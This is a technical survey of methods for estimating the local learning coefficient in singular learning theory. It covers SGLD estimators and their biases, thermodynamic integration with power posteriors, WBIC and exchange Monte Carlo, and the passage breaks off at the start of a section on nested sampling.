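# Alternative samplers and estimators for the local learning coefficient

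## The local learning coefficient and the quantities that reveal it

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, describes the shape of a model's loss around a particular setting of its parameters. Around a trained neural network's parameters is a region where the loss is within a small tolerance of its trained value. The region's volume shrinks as the tolerance does, and λ is the exponent of the shrinkage. A low λ means that many small changes to the parameters barely change the loss. The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded to deal with models whose parameters are partly redundant. Algebraic geometers call the same exponent the real log canonical threshold. Watanabe's "learning coefficient" describes a whole model and is the smallest λ over all its global minima. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues,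 2023) defines λ for each minimum separately and introduces an estimator that scales to large networks.

Interest in the LLC is mostly practical. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) cite studies in which the LLC shifted during training at the same time as the model's capabilities changed. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) use it to study grokking, the abrupt move from memorizing to generalizing that some networks make long after their training loss has stopped falling. Exact values are known for only a few families of models, such as deep linear networks, so researchers almost always have to estimate λ in practice. The various estimation methods all start from the same law about volumes.

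### How the volume shrinks

Let L(w) be the average loss of a model with parameters w over the data distribution, and let w* be a minimum. Within a small fixed ball around w*, let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters whose loss exceeds L(w*) by at most ε. If the loss curves upward quadratically in all d directions, these parameters fill an ellipsoid whose radii grow as √ε, so V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2). Steeper curvature makes the ellipsoid smaller, which reduces the constant in front but doesn't change the exponent.

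Neural networks are rarely so tidy. They are singular models: some changes to the parameters leave the predictions untouched, and the loss is flat to second order along those directions. Watanabe found the law that covers both cases:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0.

Here c is a constant, λ is a positive rational number, and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that sets the power of a logarithmic correction. At an ordinary minimum, λ = d/2 and m = 1. When the matrix of second derivatives has a zero determinant, λ is less than d/2. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) lists this property alongside several rules for computing λ. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ in terms of bits. When m = 1, specifying the parameters takes λ more bits each time an already small tolerance is halved. They prove that smooth,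 invertible changes of coordinates do not change λ, because they can only stretch volumes by bounded factors.

A network with a single hidden unit can have a degenerate minimum. In *Evidence bounds in singular models*, Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer (2020) take the prediction to be θ₁ tanh(θ₂x), with both parameters between 0 and 1, and let the true output be pure noise around zero. Setting either parameter to zero makes the prediction zero, so the best parameters fill two edges of the parameter square instead of one point. After a change of coordinates, the excess loss is u²v². The part of the unit square where u²v² ≤ ε has area √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2, whereas two parameters at an ordinary minimum would give λ = 1. At ε = 0.0001, the area is about 0.056 for u²v² and about 0.00008 for the bowl u² + v².

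That example generalizes because Hironaka's theorem on resolution of singularities guarantees coordinates in which the excess loss is locally a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), and the volume element gains a factor |u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|. Each coordinate then has a ratio (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). The smallest ratio is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that tie for it. Bhattacharya and colleagues give an elementary argument for how λ and m determine the probability of a small loss. If the coordinates are drawn at random from the prior, minus the logarithm of the loss is a sum of independent exponential variables whose rates are these ratios. The loss is below ε when this sum is above log(1/ε). The smallest rate gives the probability of that event its factor ε^λ, and each additional coordinate tied at that rate contributes a factor of log(1/ε).

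When separate groups of parameters contribute separate terms to the loss, their coefficients add. If the loss near a minimum is quadratic in ten directions, rises as the fourth power in one, and is constant in a hundred, then λ = 10 × ½ + ¼ + 0 = 5.25. If it were quadratic in all 111 directions, λ would be 55.5.

### The tempered posterior and its free energy

Measuring V(ε) head-on is hopeless in a million dimensions unless one samples very cleverly. Most methods work instead with a probability distribution that favours low-loss parameters. Let L_n(w) be the average loss on n training examples and φ(w) a prior density over parameters. The tempered posterior is the distribution proportional to

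φ(w) exp(−nβ L_n(w)),

where β is the inverse temperature. At β = 1, with a loss that is a negative log-likelihood, this is the usual Bayesian posterior. A smaller β flattens it and lets samples wander to higher loss.

The free energy F(β) is minus the logarithm of the constant that normalizes this density. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, states its expansion for large n at β = 1:

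F = n L_n(w*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a random term that stays bounded.

The volume law explains the middle terms. The posterior tolerates an excess loss of roughly 1/n, because anything much worse pays an exponential penalty. The prior probability of landing within that tolerance is V(1/n), or about n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1), and minus its logarithm is λ log n − (m−1) log log n. In an ordinary model λ log n becomes (d/2) log n, the familiar complexity penalty of the Bayesian information criterion. At another temperature nβ takes the place of n, in the loss term as well as in the logarithms. (Definitions vary: Watanabe's 2024 review divides the free energy by β, which moves factors of β around without changing λ.)

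The same expansion holds for the region around a single minimum w*, provided no equally good minimum nearby is more degenerate. Cullen and colleagues base their account of grokking on this expansion. When two regions have about the same training loss and n is large, the one with the smaller λ has lower free energy and therefore a larger share of the posterior.

### The gamma distribution behind the estimators

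Suppose m = 1, and draw a parameter uniformly from the ball around w*. Its excess loss, L(w) − L(w*), is below ε with probability proportional to ε^λ, so the density of the excess loss is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Tempering multiplies that density by exp(−nβε). Now measure the excess in natural units by setting t = nβε. The density becomes proportional to

t^(λ−1) e^(−t),

which is the gamma distribution with shape λ and scale 1. In words, the excess total loss (n times the average excess) multiplied by β follows a gamma distribution whose shape is the LLC. The number of parameters, the curvature and the choice of coordinates have all dropped out.

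Singular learning theory usually introduces λ more abstractly. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Imai, 2019) defines −λ as the largest pole of a zeta function obtained by raising the excess loss to a complex power z and integrating. The pole comes from the density ε^(λ−1), because integrating ε^z ε^(λ−1) from 0 to 1 gives 1/(z + λ), which is infinite at z = −λ.

A sampler uses the loss on n examples because the true average loss L is unavailable. In Watanabe's 2012 proof, the resulting sampling error multiplies the integrand t^(λ−1)e^(−t) by exp(√(βt) ξ), where ξ is a random quantity of ordinary size that depends on the data. This factor distorts the gamma distribution at β = 1 and tends to 1 as β shrinks. But nβ has to stay large, or the distribution spreads beyond the region where the volume law is accurate. Choosing β = 1/log n makes β small while keeping nβ large. For a million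 examples, β ≈ 0.072 and nβ ≈ 72,000.

A gamma distribution with shape λ and scale 1 has mean and variance λ. Combined with the identities F′(β) = E[nL_n] and F″(β) = −Var[nL_n], this gives five quantities from which we can obtain λ. In the table, E and Var are the mean and variance under the tempered posterior.

| Quantity | Relation to λ when m = 1 | Needs the loss at the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
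| Mean loss at one temperature | nβ (E[L_n] − L_n(w*)) ≈ λ | Yes |
| Variance of the loss at one temperature | (nβ)² Var[L_n] ≈ λ | No |
| Mean loss across temperatures | slope of E[nL_n] against 1/β ≈ λ | No |
| Free energy across temperatures | slope of F(β) − nβL_n(w*) against log β ≈ λ | Yes |
| Volume | slope of log V(ε) against log ε ≈ λ | Yes |

If loss is energy and 1/β is temperature, the third row is a heat capacity, the rate at which mean energy rises with temperature. LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, develop this analogy and call the quantity the "learning capacity". The equipartition theorem assigns ½ to every quadratic degree of freedom, so a model with K well-determined parameters has a capacity of K/2. LaMont and Wiggins show by example that this rule fails when the loss is no longer quadratic in some directions, just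 as it fails for real gases and solids. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, use the number of training examples as the inverse temperature and also recover half the parameter count when the loss curves upward in every direction.

### A quartic minimum, worked through

The loss L(w) = w⁴ with a single parameter is the simplest case in which counting parameters gives the wrong learning coefficient. The condition w⁴ ≤ ε holds on an interval of width 2ε^(1/4), so λ = ¼. Reducing ε by a factor of 16 halves the width of this interval, whereas for w² it would reduce the width to a quarter. A parameter count would give λ = ½. A method based on curvature would give 0, because the second derivative vanishes at zero and the method would treat the direction as completely flat.

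With a flat prior and no noise from the data, the tempered density is proportional to exp(−aw⁴), where a = nβ. Integration by parts gives 4a E[w⁴] = 1, so the mean reading, a E[w⁴], is exactly ¼. A second integration by parts gives a² E[w⁸] = 5/16, so the variance is 5/16 − 1/16 = ¼. The mean total loss is 1/(4β), which is linear in 1/β with slope ¼. The normalizing constant is proportional to a^(−1/4), so the free energy is ¼ log a plus a constant, and its slope against log β is also ¼.

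All five readings agree at every temperature, but their samples are spread much more widely than at an ordinary minimum. At nβ = 10,000, a typical displacement is about 0.07 under w⁴, compared with 0.007 under w². A sampler therefore has to travel ten times as far along the degenerate direction before its average loss is informative, and a step size that suits the steep directions of a network may be far too small to cover that distance.

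Pure powers are also an easy case because m = 1. For larger m, differentiating the free-energy expansion gives a mean reading of roughly λ − (m−1)/log(nβ), and the correction shrinks very slowly as nβ grows. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, solves the loss u²v² exactly under a Gaussian prior of width σ centred on the singular point. The mean reading falls short of the true ½ by about 1/(log(16nβσ⁴) − 0.577). With nβ = 10,000 and σ = 2, the reading is about 0.43, and reaching 0.49 would require nβσ⁴ to be around 10⁴². No sampler can remove this shortfall, because it is a property of the exact distribution at a finite temperature.

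### The standard estimator

Lau and colleagues start from the local free energy. Rearranging its expansion suggests (F − nL_n(w*))/log n as an estimate of λ, but nobody can compute F for a network directly, and confining a sampler to a small ball is awkward. They make two substitutions. A quadratic penalty of strength γ replaces the ball, so that samples come from the density proportional to

exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²).

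The mean total loss at β = 1/log n then replaces the free energy, which Watanabe had proved legitimate to leading order for a compact parameter space. The result is the mean-loss estimator:

λ̂ = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

In practice, w* is found by training, so the same data are used to choose w* and to measure the loss around it. Lau and colleagues saw no harm from this reuse in their tests on deep linear networks.

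To draw the samples they use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Starting from w*, each step adds

Δw = (η/2) [−nβ ∇L_b(w) + γ(w* − w)] + Gaussian noise of variance η,

where η is the step size and L_b is the average loss on a random minibatch of b examples. The gradient pulls toward low loss, the penalty pulls toward w*, and the noise keeps the chain moving. With full gradients and vanishingly small steps, the balance between pull and noise would reproduce the target density under mild conditions. SGLD takes finite steps with noisy gradients and has no test that accepts or rejects a step, so it only approximates that balance. In return each sample costs about as much as one step of ordinary training, and the minibatch loss needed for the average comes free with the gradient. For deep linear networks of around 100 million parameters, Lau and colleagues ran chains of 50,000 steps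 with η = 2 × 10⁻⁸, γ = 1 and minibatches of 500, and averaged only the last tenth of each chain.

They call the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain has not spread out by the time it stops, so the estimate is low. If it is too large, numerical error pushes the estimate up or makes the chain diverge. With the loss w⁴, for example, the chain can diverge because the gradient grows as w³. Once |w| exceeds 1/√(ηnβ), a gradient step overshoots the minimum and lands farther out on the other side, and the next step overshoots by more. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the usual convergence proofs for SGLD exclude such losses by assumption, and that a deep linear network with N layers has a loss of degree 2N, so the case for using SGLD on degenerate models is empirical.

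### What the penalty does to the answer

The penalty changes the distribution whose average the estimator takes, and for a quadratic direction the change is easy to compute. Let the excess loss along one direction be hw²/2, where w is now the displacement from w* and h is the curvature. The penalized density is Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh + γ). Multiplying nβh/2 by that variance gives the direction's contribution to λ̂:

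s/2, where s = nβh / (nβh + γ).

Without the penalty, a direction's contribution would be ½. The factor s is close to 1 for stiff directions and close to 0 for soft ones, with the crossover at h = γ/(nβ). For a million examples and γ = 1, the crossover is at h ≈ 0.000014, so a direction with h = 0.01 contributes almost the full ½. With γ = 1,000, the same direction has s ≈ 0.42 and contributes 0.21.

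A weaker penalty is enough to distort the reading in degenerate directions. For the loss w⁴ at nβ = 10,000, a penalty with γ = 1 lowers the mean reading only from 0.25 to 0.249. With γ = 1,000 the reading falls to about 0.023, because the penalty keeps the samples much closer to the minimum than the quartic loss alone would. A strong penalty therefore removes most of the contribution from the directions that distinguish degenerate minima from ordinary ones.

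Finite step sizes, by contrast, bias the estimate upward. Cai computes the stationary variance of an unadjusted Langevin chain in a quadratic direction. In the notation used here, that direction's contribution becomes (s/2)/(1 − η(nβh + γ)/4), which grows without limit as η(nβh + γ) approaches 4. In Cai's test on the loss w², a step size that inflates the contribution by about 5% gave an estimate of 0.526, where the true value is ½. Because all directions in a network share a single η, the stiffest one limits the step size for the rest, even though their curvatures differ by many orders of magnitude.

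Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 when there are problems with the chains, and warn that at larger values the penalty overwhelms the gradient of the loss. They conjecture that the coefficient of the penalized problem equals the true LLC under suitable conditions on γ, but they don't prove this or specify the conditions. Hitchcock and Hoogland use the same penalty and acknowledge that it departs from the theory, which assumes a bounded neighbourhood.

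At large scale, there may be no γ that keeps the chain local while still letting the loss gradient affect it. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports a median final displacement for its SGLD chains of 4.76 times the typical size of a weight, which is hard to call local. Holding the chains to 0.05 of that size would take γ ≈ 700,000, seven orders of magnitude above the setting in use. At that strength the loss gradient is negligible and the chain samples the penalty alone, which is the case s ≈ 0.

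### Two separate choices

The mean-loss estimator and SGLD are usually used together, but either can be used without the other. Lau and colleagues note that their definition does not prescribe how to approximate the average over the posterior, and that they chose SGLD for its computational efficiency. An alternative method can therefore change how the samples are drawn, what is computed from them, or both.

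*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) keeps the mean-loss formula and changes only the sampler, replacing plain SGLD with a preconditioned version that addresses the spread of curvatures by giving each parameter its own step size. Cai keeps the usual penalized SGLD chain but computes the variance of the loss, a statistic Imai proposed for λ in 2019. Metropolis-adjusted and Hamiltonian methods also change the sampler, while estimates from several temperatures change the statistic. Methods that measure volume directly replace both the tempered posterior and the statistic.

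Keeping the choices separate helps explain why two methods disagree. In a quadratic direction, the mean reading is s/2, but by Cai's calculation the variance reading is s²/2. At s = ½, perfect sampling gives a mean reading of 0.25 and a variance reading of 0.125, while the true value is 0.5. But if two samplers disagree when reporting the same statistic at the same β and γ, at least one of the chains is inaccurate, because the exact answer is the same for both.

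## Thermodynamic integration and power posteriors, 1998 to 2017

A chain of samples gives an average loss directly, but not the free energy F, because the normalizing constant cancels whenever a sampler compares the density at two points. Thermodynamic integration recovers F by changing the temperature in steps and adding up the changes in F. *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Friel, McKeone and colleagues, 2015) traces the idea to Kirkwood's 1935 work in physics on fluid mixtures. Gelman and Meng reviewed it for statisticians in 1998. In 2008 Friel and Pettitt applied it to the marginal likelihood of Bayesian models, as *Estimating the evidence* (Friel and Wyse, 2011) describes. They called the tempered posteriors "power posteriors" because each one raises the likelihood to the power β, and the method is now known by that name.

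### From average losses to a free energy

Write the free energy out in full:

F(β) = −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−nβ L_n(w)) dw.

Differentiating with respect to β brings a factor of nL_n(w) down from the exponent and puts the original integral in the denominator:

F′(β) = ∫ nL_n(w) φ(w) exp(−nβ L_n(w)) dw / ∫ φ(w) exp(−nβ L_n(w)) dw.

The right-hand side is the average total loss under the tempered posterior, E_β[nL_n], which any sampler can estimate. At β = 0 only the prior is left, and it integrates to 1, so F(0) = 0. Therefore

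F(1) = ∫₀¹ E_β[nL_n] dβ.

This is exact for every n and every proper prior, whether the model is singular or not. In practice the calculation has four steps.

1. Choose inverse temperatures 0 = β₀ < β₁ < … < β_J = 1.
2. At each β_j, run a Markov chain that samples the tempered posterior, and discard the early part of the chain.
3. Average the total loss over the rest of the chain. Call the result U_j.
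4. Apply the trapezium rule: add up (β_j − β_{j−1})(U_{j−1} + U_j)/2 over the J intervals.

In *Improving power posterior estimation of statistical evidence*, Friel, Hurn and Wyse (2012) start at β = 1 and work downwards, beginning each chain where an earlier one stopped. The method doesn't depend on the kind of chain, so it could use SGLD as easily as an exact sampler. *Target-aware Bayesian inference via generalized thermodynamic integration* (2025) describes thermodynamic integration as popular for its reliability, even in high-dimensional problems.

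### Why the small-β end is the hardest

By the gamma law, the average excess total loss is λ/β when nβ is large. The integrand therefore rises steeply as β falls, leveling off only when nβ is around 1 or less and the samples spread over the whole prior. Integrating λ/β from 1/n to 1 gives λ log n, the complexity term in the free energy. Each factor of ten in β contributes the same amount, about 2.3λ. With a million examples, two thirds of λ log n comes from values of β below 0.01. A grid of 100 equal steps would put that whole range inside its first interval.

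Friel, Hurn and Wyse, for example, fit mixtures of Gaussians to the velocities of 82 galaxies. The average log-likelihood under the prior is around −430,000, while the log marginal likelihood is about −229. With ten equal steps, the trapezium rule would interpolate linearly across the first tenth of the range, and that interval alone would add roughly 21,500 to the estimated free energy.

Friel and Pettitt's remedy is the schedule β_j = (j/J)^5. At J = 100, the smallest non-zero temperature is 10⁻¹⁰, and 39 of the 100 non-zero temperatures are below 0.01. *19 dubious ways to compute the marginal likelihood of a phylogenetic tree* (2018) contrasts this schedule with an earlier scheme by Lartillot and Philippe, who used equal spacing and Simpson's rule.

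A result by Calderhead and Girolami, which Friel, McKeone and colleagues also use, helps explain why a fifth power works. If one draws temperatures at random, the sampling variance is lowest when their density is proportional to the root-mean-square log-likelihood at each β. For the excess loss, that quantity is proportional to 1/β, so the ideal density puts equal numbers of temperatures in every factor of ten. The schedule (j/J)^c has a density proportional to β^(1/c − 1), or β^(−0.8) when c = 5. This is close to the ideal, and the schedule includes β = 0, which a purely logarithmic grid cannot include.

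### A better quadrature rule, for almost nothing

Even on a sensible grid the trapezium rule overestimates F, because the loss curve bends upward and the straight segments lie above it. Friel, Hurn and Wyse noticed that the samples already contain what is needed to correct this. The slope of the average-loss curve is −Var[nL_n], so each chain supplies the slope at its temperature as well as the height. Their correction subtracts

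(β_j − β_{j−1})² (Var_{j−1} − Var_j) / 12

from each interval, where Var_j is the variance of the total loss at β_j.

The gain is easy to calculate for the curve λ/β. If neighbouring temperatures differ by a factor of two, the area under the curve between them is 0.693λ. The trapezium rule gives 0.750λ, an error of 8%, and the corrected rule gives 0.6875λ, an error of less than 1%. These relative errors are the same for any λ.

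Friel, Hurn and Wyse first tested the correction on two linear regressions for the strength of 42 specimens of radiata pine, where the marginal likelihood can be computed exactly. They ran 10,000 iterations at each temperature and repeated the experiment 100 times. With ten temperatures on the fifth-power schedule, the error in the first model's log marginal likelihood averaged −0.657 without the correction and 0.097 with it. With 100 temperatures, the average errors were −0.0059 and 0.0005. The correction added less than 1% to the running time.

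They also tried choosing temperatures adaptively. Their rule finds the interval with the largest possible discretization error, extends the tangent lines from its two ends, and places the next temperature where the lines cross. On the pine data with ten temperatures, this reduced the uncorrected error to −0.436 and the corrected error to 0.043. With 50 temperatures, the choice of schedule made little difference.

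The second, harder test used two logistic regressions predicting diabetes in 532 Pima women, with a vague prior. With ten temperatures, the uncorrected rule had an average error of −3.68 for the first model. Making every chain ten times longer only changed the error to −3.64, which shows that it came from the temperature grid rather than from too little sampling. The corrected rule with adaptive temperatures had an error of 0.65 at ten temperatures and 0.04 at twenty. In the galaxy runs, the variance estimates became unreliable when the chains were very short, and Friel, Hurn and Wyse suggest using a moderate number of long chains rather than many short ones.

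The stepping-stone method (Xie et al., 2011) uses the same samples but avoids quadrature. It estimates the ratio of normalizing constants at neighbouring temperatures by averaging exp(−(β_{j+1} − β_j) nL_n) over the samples at β_j, then multiplies the ratios together. On the diabetes data with ten temperatures, its average error was −0.02. But the estimate of each ratio is reliable only if the distributions at the two temperatures overlap enough. Under the gamma law, if β doubles at each step, the mean square of the exponential is (4/3)^λ times the square of its mean. That factor is 4.2 at λ = 5 and more than 10^100,000 at λ = 10⁶. The trapezium rule is cruder, but its relative error stays at 8%, so it is safer for large networks.

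The averages are noisy, which adds to the quadrature error. Oates and colleagues (2014), in *The Controlled Thermodynamic Integral for Bayesian Model Comparison*, reduce this noise with control variates, a technique they took from physics. A control variate is a function whose mean is known to be zero, so adding any multiple of it to the loss doesn't change the average. Integration by parts gives many such functions. In one dimension, if p is the density and ψ is a smooth function that behaves well at the edges, then ψ″ + ψ′(log p)′ has mean zero.

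For the loss w⁴ with a flat prior and a = nβ, choosing ψ = w²/2 gives the zero-mean function 1 − 4aw⁴. Adding a quarter of this function to the sampled value aw⁴ gives exactly ¼, the value of λ, for every sample, so the estimate has no sampling noise. For the loss w², the same ψ yields exactly ½ for every sample.

Real losses are not pure powers, and one has to fit the coefficients of ψ to the samples. Friel, McKeone and colleagues describe the improvement from combining control variates with the corrected quadrature as dramatic. *Neural Control Variates for Variance Reduction* (2018) reports more mixed results on the Goodwin oscillator, a model of a biochemical feedback loop. Some control variates hardly reduced the variance on held-out samples, although one built from a neural network did well. A full quadratic ψ in a million parameters has about 5 × 10¹¹ coefficients, so only a much sparser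 ψ, such as one with a single squared term per parameter, is conceivable for a network.

### Getting λ out of the free energy

Given F(1), one can compute (F(1) − nL_n(w*))/log n, the estimate that Lau and colleagues started from. Its weakness is that the bounded term in the free-energy expansion, once divided by log n, shrinks very slowly as n grows. At n = 10⁶, log n is 13.8, so a constant of 3 adds about 0.22 to the estimate, and halving that error would require n = 10¹².

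A constant of 3 is also optimistic for a network. Nagata and Mototake (2024), in *Algebraic Geometrical Analysis of Metropolis Algorithm When Parameters Are Non-identifiable*, derive the constant as minus the logarithm of Γ(λ) times a factor that depends on the prior and the shape of the minimum, and it can grow with the number of parameters. With a standard Gaussian prior centred on w* and a loss with curvature h = 0.01 in every direction, each direction contributes ½ log(1 + nh) to the free energy. At n = 10⁶, dividing by log n gives 0.333 per direction instead of the true 0.5, so the estimate is a third too low regardless of the number of directions.

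A slope removes the constant. In the same example, the slope of F(β) − nβL_n(w*) against log β between β = 0.1 and β = 1 is 0.4998 per direction. One can also plot free energies against log n for datasets of different sizes, but then every size needs its own set of chains, and the random part of F changes from one dataset to the next. (When m > 1 the slope against log β still carries the slow correction from the logarithm in the volume law.)

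Let λ̂(β) = nβ(E_β[L_n] − L_n(w*)) be the mean-loss estimator at inverse temperature β. Since F′(β) is the average total loss, the change in F(β) − nβL_n(w*) between β₁ and β₂ is the integral of λ̂(β)/β over that range. Dividing this change by log(β₂/β₁) gives the slope, which is therefore the average of λ̂(β) on a logarithmic scale. Used this way, thermodynamic integration averages the standard estimator over temperatures, and it requires no samples near the prior, where sampling takes the most compute.

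Averaging over temperatures does not reduce precision if the gamma law holds throughout the range and the samples are independent. In that case, N samples at each of J logarithmically spaced temperatures give a variance of λ/(JN), the same as JN samples at one temperature. Using several temperatures also makes it possible to check whether λ̂(β) is flat. It does not protect against errors that every temperature shares, such as those caused by a step size that is too large or an incorrect value of L_n(w*).

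A normalized Gaussian prior with precision γ, centered at w*, makes the integral local and the starting distribution at β = 0 trivial to sample. But the Gaussian reduces the contribution of soft directions, just as the penalty does in the standard estimator. This bias is strongest at small β, and integrating over β cannot remove it.

### Exchange Monte Carlo

Running chains at many temperatures makes another trick possible. A cold chain (large β) tends to get stuck in one low-loss region, while a hot one moves freely. Exchange Monte Carlo, also known as replica exchange or parallel tempering, lets the chains trade places. Hukushima and Nemoto (1996), in *Exchange Monte Carlo Method and Application to Spin Glass Simulations*, run all the chains side by side and every so often propose to swap the states of two neighbours. If the neighbours have inverse temperatures β₁ < β₂ and total losses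 U₁ and U₂, the swap goes through with probability

min(1, exp((β₂ − β₁)(U₂ − U₁))).

When the colder chain has the higher loss, the swap always happens. The rule leaves every chain's distribution unchanged. Hukushima and Nemoto restrict swaps to neighbouring chains because the chance of acceptance falls exponentially with the gap in β between them.

How often neighbours swap depends on λ. Nagata and Watanabe (2008) studied the rate for large n in *Asymptotic behavior of exchange ratio in exchange Monte Carlo method*, and when m = 1 the gamma law leads to an explicit formula in a few lines. The average swap rate is twice the probability that the colder chain has the higher loss, an identity that Nabika, Nagata and colleagues (2025) derive in *Sequential Exchange Monte Carlo*. The two excess losses are t₁/β₁ and t₂/β₂, where t₁ and t₂ are independent gamma variables with shape λ. The colder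 loss is higher when t₁/(t₁ + t₂) is below β₁/(β₁ + β₂). That fraction follows a beta distribution, symmetric about ½, whose density at ½ is 2Γ(λ+½)/(√π Γ(λ)). For a small gap Δβ, the cutoff lies about Δβ/(4β) below ½, so

swap rate ≈ 1 − (Δβ/β) Γ(λ+½) / (√π Γ(λ)).

When λ is large the ratio of gamma functions is close to √λ, and the rate is approximately 1 − (Δβ/β)√(λ/π).

At λ = 5 the factor multiplying Δβ/β is 1.23, so chains whose temperatures differ by 10% swap about 88% of the time. At λ = 10⁶ the factor is 564, so chains whose temperatures differ by 10% almost never swap, and even those that differ by 0.1% swap only about 48% of the time.

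Nabika and colleagues give a swap rate of ½ as the best target for a scheme that alternates between odd and even pairs. Under the exact beta distribution, a rate of ½ at λ = 5 lets neighbouring temperatures differ by a factor of 1.55, so 32 steps cover the range from β = 10⁻⁶ to 1. At λ = 10⁶ they can differ by only 0.095%, so the same range takes about 14,500 steps, each with its own copy of the network. Covering a single factor of ten in β would take 2,400 steps. The number of temperatures grows as √λ, which fits a rule from physics in Iba's survey *Extended Ensemble Monte Carlo* that the number of replicas grows as the square root of the system's size when the heat capacity per particle is constant. Here λ is the total heat capacity.

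States also take longer to traverse a ladder with more temperatures. According to Nabika and colleagues, the time to go from one end to the other and back grows as the square of the number of temperatures if the sampler chooses between the odd and even pairs at random, and linearly if it strictly alternates between them.

Each chain also needs a suitable step size. Nagata and Mototake show how the acceptance rate of the Metropolis algorithm, which proposes random steps and accepts or rejects each one, depends on the singularity when the steps are large. To keep the rate constant as β rises by a factor of 10,000, the step must shrink by a factor of 100 for the loss w² but only 10 for w⁴. They checked the scaling on the two-parameter losses w₁²w₂² and w₁²w₂⁴, and it held for large steps once they had fitted the constant factor. Nabika and colleagues use this result to predict the step size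 at each new temperature from the step sizes at the previous two.

*Experimental Analysis of Exchange Ratio in Exchange Monte Carlo Method* compares theoretical and measured swap rates and proposes the comparison as a convergence check, which can be used when λ is known. Exchange can cause problems when estimating a *local* coefficient, because it is designed to move chains between separate minima. If the hot chains leave the neighbourhood of w*, swaps will pass their states to the cold chains. Exchange would help with the LLC only if a penalty or boundary confines every chain and the difficulty is moving along a degenerate valley inside that region.

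### Power posteriors against a single temperature

Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) replaces the integral with the average total loss at a single β. At some β this average equals F(1), and for large n that β is close to 1/log n, so WBIC uses the average at 1/log n as its estimate. In a 2017 journal paper, Friel, McKeone and colleagues investigated how much accuracy this loses.

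In theory, WBIC can be at least as precise as power posteriors. For normally distributed data with an unknown mean, WBIC at exactly the right temperature had lower sampling variance than power posteriors with ideally distributed temperatures. This held in every case tried, and the difference was orders of magnitude when n was large. Part of the reason is that power posteriors require averaging the loss at β = 0, where it varies most.

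The right temperature is unknown in practice, and 1/log n can be a poor substitute. For the pine data, n = 42, so 1/log n is 0.267, but the correct value was about 0.19. With an informative prior, WBIC overestimated the log marginal likelihoods of the two regressions by 1.8 and 1.9. These errors nearly cancelled in the ratio of marginal likelihoods, which WBIC estimated as 4,469 and power posteriors as 4,535. The exact value is 4,554. The table gives log marginal likelihoods for the first model of each pair under other priors. A "unit-information" prior carries about as much information as one observation. The reference values are exact for the pine data and, for the diabetes data, come from a Laplace approximation, which treats the posterior as Gaussian.

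| Data | Prior | Reference | Power posteriors | WBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine, n = 42 | Unit-information | −327.23 | −327.23 | −331.04 |
| Diabetes, n = 532 | Vague | −257.26 | −260.91 | −251.49 |
| Diabetes, n = 532 | Unit-information | −244.34 | −244.34 | −244.34 |

On the diabetes data with the vague prior, power posteriors took 184 times as long as the Laplace approximation, and WBIC, which uses a single temperature, took 17 times as long. Both estimates were off by several units, in opposite directions. The power-posterior error was −3.65, almost exactly what Friel, Hurn and Wyse had found on this problem with ten temperatures and no quadrature correction. They had reduced it to 0.04 by using twenty adaptively placed temperatures and the correction. The error therefore probably comes from a coarse temperature grid, in which case the comparison understates what power posteriors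 can do. WBIC has no equivalent fix, because its error comes from the choice of temperature.

Errors of this size matter when estimating λ. The first diabetes model has five coefficients, so λ = 2.5 if it is regular. If λ were estimated by dividing the free energy by log 532, WBIC's error would shift the estimate by 0.9, and the uncorrected power-posterior error would shift it by 0.6.

The only singular family in the comparison was a mixture of Gaussians. Friel, McKeone and colleagues simulated 50 datasets from three components centred at −5, 0 and 5, with n = 50 and n = 1,000, and used 40 temperatures on the fifth-power schedule. WBIC again tended to give higher marginal likelihoods than power posteriors, but there are no exact values to show which was more accurate. The test may also have been less singular than it looks. If the fitted mixture also had three components, its minima would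 be ordinary, because degeneracy appears when a mixture has more components than the data require.

For singular models, there is another theoretical reason to expect WBIC to be the noisier of the two. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* notes that WBIC's random error can grow as √log n in these models, whereas it stays bounded in regular ones. The error still vanishes relative to λ log n, but only as 1/√log n, which is 0.27 for a million examples.

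## Nested sampling and the volume of near-optimal parameters, from 2004

Thermodynamic integration computes the free energy from average losses at a series of temperatures. Nested sampling shrinks the set of allowed parameters in small steps instead of using temperatures, and it tracks the remaining volume. It therefore measures V(ε), the curve whose exponent is λ. *Nested Sampling for General Bayesian Computation* (Skilling, 2006) gives the full account of the method, which Skilling first presented in 2004. He used the volume curve to compute the marginal likelihood, but for estimating λ the curve itself is the useful result.

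### How a run measures volume

To estimate a local coefficient, nested sampling can use a uniform prior over a small ball around w*, with the ball's volume set to 1. A run then repeats a short loop.

1. Draw K parameter settings at random from the ball and compute the loss of each. These are the live points.
2. Find the live point with the highest loss, record its excess loss ε, and discard it.
3. Draw a replacement at random from the part of the ball where the loss is lower than that of the discarded point.
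4. Multiply the remaining volume by exp(−1/K) and go back to step 2.

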